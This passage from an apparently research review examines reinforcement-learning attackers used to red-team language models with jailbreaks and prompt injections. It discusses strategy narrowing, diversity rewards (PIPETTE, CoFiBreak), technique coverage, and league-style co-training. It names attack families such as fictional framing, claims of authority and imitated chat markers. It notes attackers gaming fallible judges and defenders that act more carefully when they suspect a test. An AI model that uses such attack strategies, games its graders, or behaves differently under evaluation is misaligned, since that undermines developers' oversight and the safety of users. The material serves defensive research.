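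| Overfitting | A model does well only against the opponent it trained with | KataGo's pass attacker got worse at beating an older KataGo | RL-Hammer's attacker for GPT-4o almost never beat GPT-5 |

Narrowing can lead to cycling when the defender is also learning. Suppose the defender learns to resist A until A works less often than B. B is now the better strategy, but after 20 steps in the example, a group of eight attacks has only a 6% chance of including it. If the attacker rediscovers B, the defender will have had little recent practice against it. While the defender learns to resist B, it may forget how to resist A.

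In language models, Yu and colleagues measured the forgetting that would make such a cycle possible. But Wallace and colleagues found that later copies of an attacker still beat most early defenders, at least on one type of task. In the PIPETTE study, He and colleagues mention cycling only as a risk, warning that an attacker rewarded for new strategies could go back to old ones if the record of past strategies kept only the latest.

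Narrowing and overfitting can occur separately. An attacker might have many strategies that all depend on one defender's quirks, or a single strategy that works against many defenders, like the simulation template from the 2025 competition. But training against a single defender can cause both, and GPT-Red's early versions often narrowed when trained this way.

### Why more varied wording did not fix AdvGRPO

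Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AdvGRPO's attackers came to rely on a small set of framings, mostly presenting a harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. They tried two remedies that work on the attacker's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its next token (a word or part of a word) is. If p is the probability of each possible token, the entropy is

−Σ p log p

It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

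The first remedy adapts PISmith's bonus for less predictable wording by applying it only to the first five tokens of an attack, where the attacker usually commits to an approach. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), adjusts the weight of individual tokens in each update to keep entropy roughly constant.

The researchers trained three 14-billion-parameter Qwen attackers for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1, then had each write eight attacks for every test request. They measured how much the attacks' wording overlapped and how much their meanings differed, using the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

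| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered the attacker's success rate by about ten percentage points. Raising the bonus's maximum strength by half made the attacker incoherent. OPEFO avoided this problem but hardly changed the attacks, which still almost always used a fictional thriller or crime story.

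Entropy is a poor measure of how varied an attacker's strategies are, because it measures choices between tokens. An attacker that always claims to be writing a novel, but picks evenly among eight opening words, has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.08, at that point. An attacker that picks evenly between two different strategies, each with a fixed opening, has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, so an entropy bonus would favour the first attacker.

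With the bonus, the attacker also claimed to be making documentaries, running training courses or working for a security consultancy. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider these variations superficial, because every version puts the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. They judged this by reading samples, and someone using a finer classification could reasonably count posing as a novelist and posing as a consultant as different strategies.

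The comparison shows that an attacker can end up with a narrow set of attacks even when the defender never changes. It has no figures for the untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much training reduced the variety of attacks.

### Tava's reproduction

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the change from the start of training. Tava, who works at Microsoft, as do Bullwinkel and colleagues, trained a Qwen attacker of the same size together with Phi-4-mini, a small open model. In each of 12 rounds, Tava updated the attacker twice and the defender once, rewarding the attacker only for success.

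For each of 26 harmful requests from AdvBench, the attacker wrote eight attacks. If d is the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request, the share of diversity retained is

(sum of d over all requests after training) / (sum of d over the same requests before training)

A value of 0.75 means that a quarter of the original spread has been lost. Before training began, Tava decided to call diversity reduced only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacker had become more successful. The table shows the results for three runs, with success measured on the first attempt against the original defender.

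| Run | Diversity retained after round 4 | After round 8 | After round 12 | Success rate before training | Success rate after round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

All three runs first met the conditions after round 12. In two runs, diversity increased at first, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value within the first two updates. Researchers running a much shorter experiment could have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

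The stopping point may exaggerate the decline. Tava stopped partly for budget reasons, but also after seeing that the confidence intervals for all three runs were entirely below 0.75. Diversity had fluctuated before then, dropping to 0.66 in run 1 and recovering to 0.83 two updates later. The three runs also used the same 26 requests, so their close agreement doesn't show that other requests would give the same result. Tava had set aside a larger collection of test requests but never used it.

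Longer attacks may also explain part of the decline. Even before training, long attacks had more similar embeddings than short ones, and the average attack roughly doubled in length in two of the runs. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, they retained 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 of their diversity. The confidence intervals for these figures extend above 0.75 but stay below 1, so it is clearer that diversity fell than by how much.

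An automatic classifier sorted the successful training attacks into seven families. Fictional and hypothetical framings grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests for the same content in another format, such as a translation or computer code, fell from 53% to 16%. This resembles AdvGRPO's tendency to use novels, although Tava's attacker received no description of any strategy.

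The runs narrowed to different degrees. By the end, fictional and hypothetical framings made up 79% of successes in run 1 but only 32% in run 3, where three other families each had between 17% and 30%. Yet the two runs had lost almost the same amount of embedding diversity, so that measure is a poor indicator of how many strategies an attacker still uses. The family labels are also rough, because the same embedding model produced them and no human checked them.

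### Narrow attacks as training data

A narrow attacker matters most if it leads to a weaker defender. The PIPETTE study tested whether it does by comparing attacks from RL-Hammer and PISmith. The study trained both attackers on 560 tasks from AgentDyn and kept every attack that worked during training. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. Against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 27.32% and 25.18%.

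The researchers then trained new defenders on each collection of attacks. Some learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. Others learned by supervised fine-tuning to copy what the original model did when there was no injection.

Each defender then faced three attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks: ChatInject, TAP and a genetic search. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers separating messages in a chat. TAP and the genetic search could each make about 250 attempts per task. None of the three was used to generate training attacks. The table gives the success rate of the attack that worked best against each defender.

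| Defender | Training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 8 more tasks broken |
| Llama | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 1 more |
| Llama | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 2 more |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 1 fewer |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four settings, but only the first difference is large. The two Llama rows are a weak test of whether a more successful attacker provides better training data, because the two attackers were about equally successful against Llama. Against Qwen, PISmith broke twice as many tasks, and which attacker produced the stronger defender depended on how the defender learned. The experiment shows that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee better training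 data, but not that it generally makes the data worse.

The first row may also partly reflect a trade-off with usefulness. The Qwen defender trained by reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks, while the one trained on PISmith's completed 60.8%. All these attack success rates are probably higher than they would be across AgentDojo as a whole, because He and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which static attacks had beaten the original Qwen model.

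He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's extra successes came from using the same few strategies on more tasks. To check, they had a language model score how well the strategies in each collection explained ChatInject's attacks. Although both collections kept growing, the score levelled off early for RL-Hammer and stagnated or fell for PISmith. They did not compare the scores with human judgements, and they say they have not shown that narrow coverage is the only cause of the defenders' weakness.

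In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, another study by the same team, training made a defender more vulnerable to one kind of attack. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mix of static attacks and new ones written by RL-Hammer. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered on two templates, both similar to attacks built into AgentDojo.

| | Before training | After training |
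|---|---|---|
| Success rate of InjecAgent's attacks, a family left out of training | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Average success rate of the static test attacks | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Success rate of genetic search | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 61.9% | 49.5% |

The defender became more robust on average but more vulnerable to InjecAgent's attacks, and it completed fewer ordinary tasks. He et al. argue that the defender had learned to recognise the two templates instead of ignoring injections in general. Their comparison can't confirm this because they did not train a version on the static attacks alone, so either part of the mixture could have caused the increased vulnerability.

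The improvement in the average may be less general than it looks. The starting figure of 33.3% matches the PIPETTE study's average for the same model on five families of static attack, which include the two templates. If both studies used the same five families, some of the improvement came from attacks very similar to those in the training data.

Gaps in training data can have the same effect even when the attacker hasn't narrowed its range of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite the early versions of Claude Opus 5.5, whose training on injections in tool results left them more vulnerable to instructions in pasted text. A wide range of techniques would not have filled that gap if every attack had still arrived in a tool result.

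### Can a narrow attacker still be useful?

A repetitive attacker still exposes a real weakness each time it succeeds. Suppose a defender trains only against strategy A, and A's success rate falls from 60% to 5% while strategy B's stays at 40%. An outsider who tries both and uses the more successful one now succeeds 40% of the time, down from 60%. The defender has improved, but a developer who tests it with the same narrow attacker will measure a success rate of about 5% rather than 40%.

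The results for AdvGRPO's defenders are consistent with this. Besides the gains on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, co-training with the larger attacker cut the success rate of WildGuardTest attacks from 23.7% to 1.7%. On DAN, the rate fell less, from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the smaller improvement on DAN may be due to the attacker's narrow range. DAN attacks succeeded only 10.3% of the time against AdvGame's defender, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the lower rate to more varied attacks during training.

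SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, shows how a narrowly trained defender can look robust for a while. Its developers trained it on two simple types of attack and, according to Damianakis and Psounis, reported that it also resisted stronger, unseen attacks. Nasr and colleagues later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign, using an adaptive search.

Blocking the most successful strategy first is also reasonable, because real attackers are likely to find it too. The developer could then train a new attacker against the improved defender. B would earn more reward once A was mostly blocked, and repeated rounds might uncover the weaknesses one by one. The dips and recoveries in GPT-Red's success rate during co-training fit this pattern.

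However, repeated rounds do not always produce new kinds of attack. The nine rounds in Go produced only variations of the cyclic attack. Further training against an attacker that has stopped improving can also harm the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose their defender from the point where the attacker's reward levelled off, because they expected more training only to risk overfitting to the attacker's narrow strategies.

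A new round can also fail to start because, as He and colleagues point out, an attacker starting from scratch against a much stronger defender may have too few successes to learn from. They ran only one round of attack and defence, which cannot reveal weaknesses that the defender's training creates, such as the greater vulnerability to InjecAgent's attacks in their other study.

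## How can the range of attacks be widened and measured?

More rounds of training don't reliably give an attacker new methods, so some researchers reward variety directly. To do this, they need a way to tell a new kind of attack from a reworded old one.

### Why wording is a poor guide

RL-Hammer's developers tried two rewards for varied attacks. One used BLEU, which scores how many word sequences two texts share, and the other used the distance between the texts' embeddings. According to He and colleagues, the attacker earned these rewards by changing letter case and wording or adding irrelevant text at the start, but kept using the same strategy.

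Embeddings also depend heavily on the request an attack contains. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this for jailbreaks in *CoFiBreak* using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

| Pair of attacks | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same harmful request, same strategy | 0.717 |
| Same request, different strategy | 0.649 |
| Different request, same strategy | 0.347 |

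Changing the strategy lowered the similarity by 0.068, while changing the request lowered it by 0.370, more than five times as much. With another embedding model or another list of strategies, changing the request still had two to three times the effect of changing the strategy. An attacker can therefore look varied by using one strategy on many requests.

Tava avoided this problem by comparing only attacks on the same request. Another solution is to remove the request's influence on the embeddings. Damianakis and Psounis replace goals, names and account numbers with placeholders before computing embeddings. Song and colleagues instead adjust the embeddings so that a linear model can no longer identify the request. But irrelevant text can still make two attacks with the same strategy look different.

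### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built to generate prompt injections and train defenders on them, compares explanations of how attacks work:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains how it draws the agent away from the user's task, leaving out details of the particular task. An attack that combines several strategies gets several explanations.
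2. The system turns the explanations into embeddings and finds a smaller set of vectors, called a dictionary, that it can combine to approximate them.
3. A language model names and describes each dictionary entry, and the system merges near-duplicates.
4. For each new successful attack, the system retrieves the closest entries. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack, and the system rescales the rating to an explainability score between 0 and 1.
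5. The system periodically rebuilds the dictionary. It keeps the old explanations and adds those of successful attacks that the previous dictionary explained poorly.

In the second step, let X hold the embeddings of the explanations, D the dictionary and Γ the weights used to combine its entries. The system minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α Σ|Γ|

The first term measures the error in reconstructing the explanations. The second penalizes large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few entries. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

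The attacker's reward for a new strategy is

success × (1 − explainability)

where success is 1 or 0. Suppose the dictionary's only entry is pretending that the user's task is already finished, and a rating of 1 becomes a score of 0 and a rating of 5 becomes a score of 1.

| Successful attack | Rating | Explainability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in new words that the user's task is finished | 5 | 1 | 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
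| Presents the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list | 2 | 0.25 | 1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.75 |

A failed attack gets no reward, however unusual it is, so the attacker can't increase its reward by writing nonsense. Once the dictionary includes the to-do list strategy, repeating that strategy will get almost no reward either.

The attacker also keeps its ordinary reward for success, and PIPETTE normalises the two rewards separately. Suppose all four attacks in a group succeed, three using the old strategy and one the new. The success rewards are equal, so they provide no training signal. The rewards for new strategies are 0, 0, 0 and 0.75, which give the new attack an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

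PIPETTE's attacker was also more successful than RL-Hammer and PISmith. It broke 70.5% of the training tasks at least once against Qwen3-4B and 41.1% against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its dictionaries also explained ChatInject's attacks better, although those attacks were not part of its training. The average explainability score was about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.20 and 0.35 for RL-Hammer.

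### Defenders trained on more varied attacks

He and colleagues tested whether this variety helps defenders by repeating their earlier experiment, this time with PIPETTE's attacks. The table again shows the success rate of the best attack against each defender.

| Defender | Training method | Better result from RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks | Result from PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 20.0% |
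| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's attacks produced the most robust defender in all four settings, by three to six of the 40 test tasks. Variety may not explain the whole difference, because PIPETTE also collected more attacks. Against Qwen it found 8,299, compared with PISmith's 7,132.

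These defenders also completed fewer ordinary tasks. Qwen's completion rate fell from 61.9% to 59.8% with reinforcement learning and 58.8% with fine-tuning. Llama's fell from 40.2% to 35.1% and 29.9%, respectively.

PIPETTE's own way of training defenders avoids most of this loss. Before acting, the defender checks whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The system also scores the individual tokens that the defender writes. For each token y, the score is

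log [P(y if told to ignore the injection) / P(y if told to obey it)]

The defender writes without seeing either instruction. The system adds them afterwards to measure how they would have changed the token's probability. A token with a probability of 60% under the first instruction and 20% under the second scores log 3, or about 1.1. Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely, which helps the defender learn where a long response went wrong. After training with this method, Qwen completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks and Llama 41.2%, slightly more than before.

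The next table compares the full system with other defences trained into the models. GPT-OSS-20B is an open OpenAI model that had already learned to give low priority to instructions in tool results. The columns for TAP and genetic search cover the same 40 tasks as before, and the static column averages the results of five attacks, each run on 420 tasks.

| Model | Added defence | TAP succeeds | Genetic search succeeds | Static attacks succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
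|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 13.5% | 40.2% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 29.9% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 17.7% | 93.8% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 0.5% | 84.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 50.0% | 92.5% | 47.3% | 50.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 49.5% |

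On Qwen3.6-27B, static attacks succeed almost equally often against SecOPD and PIPETTE, but genetic search succeeds six times as often against SecOPD as against PIPETTE. PIPETTE reduces usefulness slightly on ordinary tasks and more under attack. The share of user tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed fell from 97.5% to 87.5% under TAP and to 90.0% under genetic search.

These results combine more varied attacks with a new training method, so they don't show how much the variety contributed. The searches also used a small, 4-billion-parameter attacker model. A stronger attacker, or one trained against the finished defender, might do better.

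### Spreading attacks over known strategies

PIPETTE rewards strategies that are missing from its dictionary. CoFiBreak, which trains a jailbreak attacker, rewards strategies that are rare among the attacker's current attempts at the same request. It does this at two levels, the choice of strategy and the content of the attack.

At the first level, a language model labels the strategies in each message, using a fixed list. Let p_k be the share of an attack's labels that go to strategy k, and m_k the average share across the group. The reward is

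−Σ p_k log m_k − 0.3 × (−Σ p_k log p_k)

The second part slightly penalizes an attack for mixing strategies. Suppose four attacks each use a single strategy, three of them A and one B. The second part is zero for all four, so each A attack receives −log 0.75, or about 0.29, and the B attack receives −log 0.25, or about 1.39. If the attacks were split two and two, each would receive about 0.69 and the reward would favor neither strategy. CoFiBreak therefore keeps known strategies in use. PIPETTE's new-strategy reward doesn't do this, but PIPETTE stores old attacks for the defender's training.

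The second level discourages an attacker from reusing the same persona, framing or output format. It compares the attacks' embeddings after removing the request's influence, and rewards attacks that differ from others in the group and from a store of earlier attacks. An attack must pass an effectiveness threshold before it can earn either reward.

Song and colleagues trained the attacker only against Llama-3.1-8B. Given ten tries per request, it succeeded on 98.8% of AdvBench requests against that model and 71.0% against Claude Opus 4.6. Across three frontier models, it succeeded with 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as the best competing method. They counted strategies using a different list from the one used in training, so the attacker had not simply learned to satisfy the training labels.

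The models also had different weaknesses. GPT-5 mini was most vulnerable to fictional framings, and Claude Opus 4.6 to requests that drew out instructions step by step. Because of differences like these, training an attacker against many defenders helps widen its range of attacks.

An archive such as Rainbow Teaming's grid can preserve variety without a special reward, because each attack competes only with others in its cell. In the earlier example of strategies A and B, B almost disappeared because A worked more often. If each strategy had its own cell, the best B attack would stay in the archive however well A worked.

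The share of cells filled also measures coverage, but it depends on how the designers define the cells. In a grid of ten types of harm and ten styles of attack, an attacker fills ten of the 100 cells whether it uses one style for every harm or all ten styles for a single harm.

AUTOPI measures the range of attacks by technique alone, using PIAtlas, a published taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how the text is constructed, whatever the attacker's goal or method of delivery. The version that Damianakis and Psounis use has six broad classes, such as disguising the text's source or giving the model a reason to comply. These divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. A technique counts as covered if at least one of AUTOPI's successful attacks uses it.

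The table compares attackers on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B. Attackers with more successes have more chances to cover a technique, so the last column gives the average number of techniques covered by 98 successes.

| Attacker | Techniques covered (of 34) | Sub-techniques covered (of 132) | Techniques covered by 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, trying every sub-technique | 31 | 78 | 22.9 |
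| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 20.4 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 21 | 38 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | 18.9 |
| AUTOPI, rewriting the fixed attack | 20 | 35 | 14.9 |

The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke about twice as many scenarios as AUTOPI's full sweep, but over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. No single technique appeared in more than 72% of the sweep's successes.

AUTOPI's lead over PIMiner is much smaller when both have the same number of successes. PIMiner leads on the scenarios from the 2025 competition, where eight successes covered 16.9 techniques for PIMiner and 8.8 for AUTOPI. PIMiner combined about five techniques in each attack there, while AUTOPI used fewer than two. An attacker can therefore get a high technique count by putting many techniques into each attack, even if its attacks are all similar.

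The three rival attackers together covered 28 techniques on AgentDojo, six more than the best of them covered alone. Running several different attackers could therefore provide much of the sweep's breadth.

### When success and coverage disagree

He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe a Google system that also chooses what harm to attempt and where to place the attack. Each test combines a harmful consequence, an attack method and an environment, such as a calendar or an email inbox. One part of the system, the explorer, looks for new combinations. Another, the exploiter, repairs promising attacks and tries them in other settings. (This exploiter reuses known weaknesses, so it is not an exploiter agent in the sense used in games.)

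The researchers tested each part alone and both together, counting every combination that succeeded at least once as a distinct vulnerability.

| Version | Tests that succeed | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explorer only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploiter had the higher success rate but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities as the explorer. Using them together improved both the success rate and the number of vulnerabilities found, so a broader search does not have to be less successful. ASPIRE writes the user's request as well as the attack, which gives it more freedom than attackers that work with fixed tasks, and its success rates aren't directly comparable with theirs.

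One method that caused nine kinds of harm in each of nine environments could produce the same count of 81 vulnerabilities. ASPIRE therefore also measures how evenly the successful attacks are spread over methods and over consequences, on a scale from 0 to 1. With four different attacker models, the score for methods stayed between 0.77 and 0.79, while the score for consequences ranged from 0.59 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Flash-Lite's methods were about as varied as Flash's, but it kept causing the same few kinds of harm.

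Coverage can also change which defence looks best. PIGuard lowered ASPIRE's success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PIGuard. Neither defence reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

Google DeepMind also rewards variety in red-teaming. Damianakis and Psounis cite its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which describes an attacker that earns reward for fundamentally different ways of manipulating a model, not for new wordings. Google DeepMind has not published its list of strategies or any coverage figures, so outsiders cannot compare this attacker's range with that of other attackers.

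The earlier result that an adaptive attacker broke more scenarios when limited to turn injection also comes from the Gemini report. This restriction resembles TStarBot-X's specific exploiters, each of which started from one unit or strategy. A developer could test an attacker limited to each known technique separately and report the worst result.

Wallace and colleagues want GPT-Red to be a single attacker that can produce different kinds of attack even for the same goal and environment, so that they don't have to train many specialised attackers. The turn-injection result suggests that specialists may still find failures that a general attacker misses.

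### Limits of technique coverage

A taxonomy contains only techniques people have already identified. AUTOPI could cover all 34 techniques and still miss a weakness that nobody has described, or one that depends on where the attack appears. PIPETTE's dictionary can grow during training, but only after the attacker has found a new strategy that works.

A technique also counts once whether it worked in one scenario or in hundreds, so a high score can come partly from techniques that rarely succeed.

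The labels are another source of error, because language models assign them. In the AUTOPI study, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each attack three times, and a label usually counted if at least two of the three agreed. Judged against one author's labels, 89% of the sub-technique labels from a single pass were correct, and the pass found 87% of the labels the author considered correct. A safety filter blocked some labelling requests, which excluded 10% of the scenarios PIMiner had broken on AgentDojo and 5% of those broken by the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, so the measured coverage of both attackers may be slightly too low.

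Labelling errors matter more when labels determine an attacker's reward. PIPETTE's attacker could learn to write familiar attacks that the grading model mistakes for new ones, as other attackers have learned to fool the judges that decide whether an attack succeeded.

Few researchers have tested whether wider coverage makes defenders more robust. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* found that it does for jailbreaks when the number of training examples is held equal. PIPETTE's four comparisons suggest the same for prompt injections, but the attack collections also differed in size. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on AUTOPI's attacks, but they propose training defenders on attacks from different systems with equal training budgets, then testing them against adaptive attacks left out of training.

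## How well does the league model fit language models?

A single attacker rewarded for variety tries to do many jobs that a league would divide among several agents. Two studies from late 2026 come closer to a league than most earlier work on language models, though neither copies AlphaStar's full design.

### The closest published systems

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains four attackers and four defenders together. All eight share one frozen language model, and each adds its own small set of trainable weights, so the population takes little extra memory. The attackers hide known types of security flaw in changes to real programs, and the defenders review the changes. Every 50 rounds, the system replaces the weakest agent with a slightly altered copy of a survivor or a blend of two survivors. An agent's ranking depends partly on how much it differs from its peers, which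 protects unusual strategies. The researchers also used this method to train a guard model that screens prompts for jailbreaks.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains one attacker and one defender on prompt injections, but each also faces frozen past versions of the other. Both models are current in 40% of the attacked tasks, one is a past version in 50%, and the remaining 10% use fixed attack templates.

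Ma and colleagues' small 2023 experiment still appears to be the only one that uses PSRO to red-team language models. Later researchers have combined PSRO with language models for other purposes. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each best response as a program that plays a game. *COvolve* (2026) uses language models to generate both policies and the environments that test them. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) applies a version of PSRO to persuasion games, with prompts as the strategies. *PoolFlip* (2025) applies PSRO to a simulated cyber-defence game and describes such methods as still new in cybersecurity.

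| Part of a league | Nearest counterpart for language models | Has anyone reported building it? |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | The defender in co-training, such as Zhang and colleagues' | Yes |
| Main exploiter | Pahwa and colleagues' four attackers, which train against the current defenders | Yes, apart from the resets |
| League exploiter | Wallace and colleagues' GPT-Red, which attacks many defenders, including past models | Partly; nobody has reported running one alongside main exploiters |
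| Past agents | Zhang and colleagues' frozen attackers and defenders, four of each in use at a time | On a small scale; AlphaStar kept almost 900 |
| Resets | Pahwa and colleagues' replacement of weak agents with variants of stronger ones | No; nobody has reported sending an attacker back to its starting point after it succeeds |
| Matchmaking by win rate | Zhang and colleagues' preference for past opponents with high recent rewards | Mostly |

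AlphaStar's exploiters return to the imitation network when they are reset. An ordinary language model would be a poor equivalent because it would rarely beat a well-trained defender. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned their attacker on 3,995 successful attack conversations generated by other models. Fine-tuning raised its success rate against the original defender from 38.8% to 49.6%, so a model prepared this way might be a suitable starting point.

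### Fallible judges

StarCraft's software decides who has won. Pahwa and colleagues get close to this certainty in code security by running every change in an isolated copy of the program. An attacker asked to plant a flaw is rewarded only if the program still works and a real exploit succeeds. A judge that only reads the code is less reliable. On a set of 600 changes, it wrongly flagged 18.3% of those that no exploit could trigger and missed 4.6% of the exploitable ones. Jailbreaks can't be checked by running an exploit, so the researchers train against a frozen classifier and acknowledge that the system inherits the classifier's blind spots.

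Grading programs can also misjudge. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases. In one example, the defender's instructions forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation.

A league could spread such false successes, because an attacker that fools the judge gains a higher rating, and a tournament that breeds from highly rated agents would then copy the trick. AlphaStar's league needed no judge, but *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains one as a third model alongside the attacker and defender, using labels decided by a majority vote of several experts.

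### New tools and new weaknesses

StarCraft's publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's matches on the public server. DeepMind didn't retrain the agents, and they played only on the four maps that remained from the old set. But a company that gives its AI agent access to email can't restrict attackers to the agent's older tools. Past attackers have never practised on email either, so the agent's success against all of them is little evidence that it can use email safely.

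OpenAI partly addresses this by drawing GPT-Red's tasks from its models' ordinary training, so the attacker's practice can expand as the models learn to do more.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how much robustness can depend on the setting. Their own test uses an attacker from the defender's training run, while AgentLAB, an outside benchmark, uses attacks written by GPT-5.4. The final stage of training fine-tunes the defender on examples of two other models completing tasks safely under attack.

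| Defender | Attacks that succeed in their own test | Attacks that succeed on AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| After co-training with past opponents | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| After the final fine-tuning | 0.2% | 14.1% |

The last stage nearly eliminated successful attacks in the first test but made little difference on AgentLAB. The two tests used different attackers and different tasks, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

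### A defender also has to serve users

Zhang and colleagues' rewards show why the contest is not zero-sum. The attacker gets 0.05 for a failed attack in the correct format.

| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, user's task completed | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Attack fails, user's task not completed | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| Attack succeeds | 1 | −1 | 0 |

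The attacker gains nothing by making the defender abandon its task, so it has no reason to look for attacks that do only that, even though a real attacker might want to. A game that isn't zero-sum can also have several equilibria with different payoffs, in which case there is no single value of the game from which to measure exploitability.

Go avoids much of the trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Tseng and colleagues chose it partly because a Go program can, in principle, become robust without losing ordinary strength, whereas a language model can always block more attacks by refusing more requests.

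*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (Raj and Deb, 2026) proposes scoring populations of attackers and defenders on several criteria at once. Suppose one defender blocks 95% of attacks and refuses 5% of harmless requests, while another blocks 90% and refuses 1%. Neither is better on both counts, so the method would keep both and let the developer choose. Raj and Deb have not yet tested the idea on language models.

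### Shipping one model

Suppose two attackers have these success rates against two defenders.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 60% | 10% |
| Attacker B | 10% | 50% |

If a share q of requests goes to Defender 1 and the rest to Defender 2, the attackers' success rates are

A: 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.5q

B: 0.1q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.4q

The two rates are equal when q = 4/9, or about 44%, and both attackers then succeed about 32% of the time. PSRO would find this equilibrium for the table. But a developer usually ships one model, and the stronger attacker succeeds 60% of the time against Defender 1 and 50% against Defender 2. Sending each request to a randomly chosen model would keep the rate at 32%, but the developer would have to run both models, and an attacker who could retry would soon reach the more vulnerable one.

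Pahwa and colleagues also deploy only their highest-rated defender. The same problem arises in games. AlphaStar's relative population performance describes a mixture of agents, but each human opponent faced a single agent.

Unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, a language model has the advantage of seeing its opponent's move before responding. Wen and colleagues model red-teaming as a sequential game of this kind. A single model that matched Defender 2 against A and Defender 1 against B would hold both attackers to 10%. A population could help train such a model by exposing it to both attackers, provided that learning to resist one doesn't make it forget how to resist the other.

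### Defenders that recognise a test

A StarCraft agent has no reason to play differently in a test, but a language model might notice an invented email address or an implausible task and become more careful. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time when the defender suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of evaluation runs but only 10% of real tasks, attacks will succeed 2.8% of the time in evaluation and 9.1% of the time in real use.

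Suspicion could also make a model less careful, as the success of the simulation template in the 2025 competition suggests.

Adding more attackers will not correct either error if they all attack the defender in the same artificial setting. GPT-Red's training tasks may be harder to recognise as artificial because most start as ordinary work, and its attack on OpenAI's office vending machine targeted an agent in real use.

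### What a league could add

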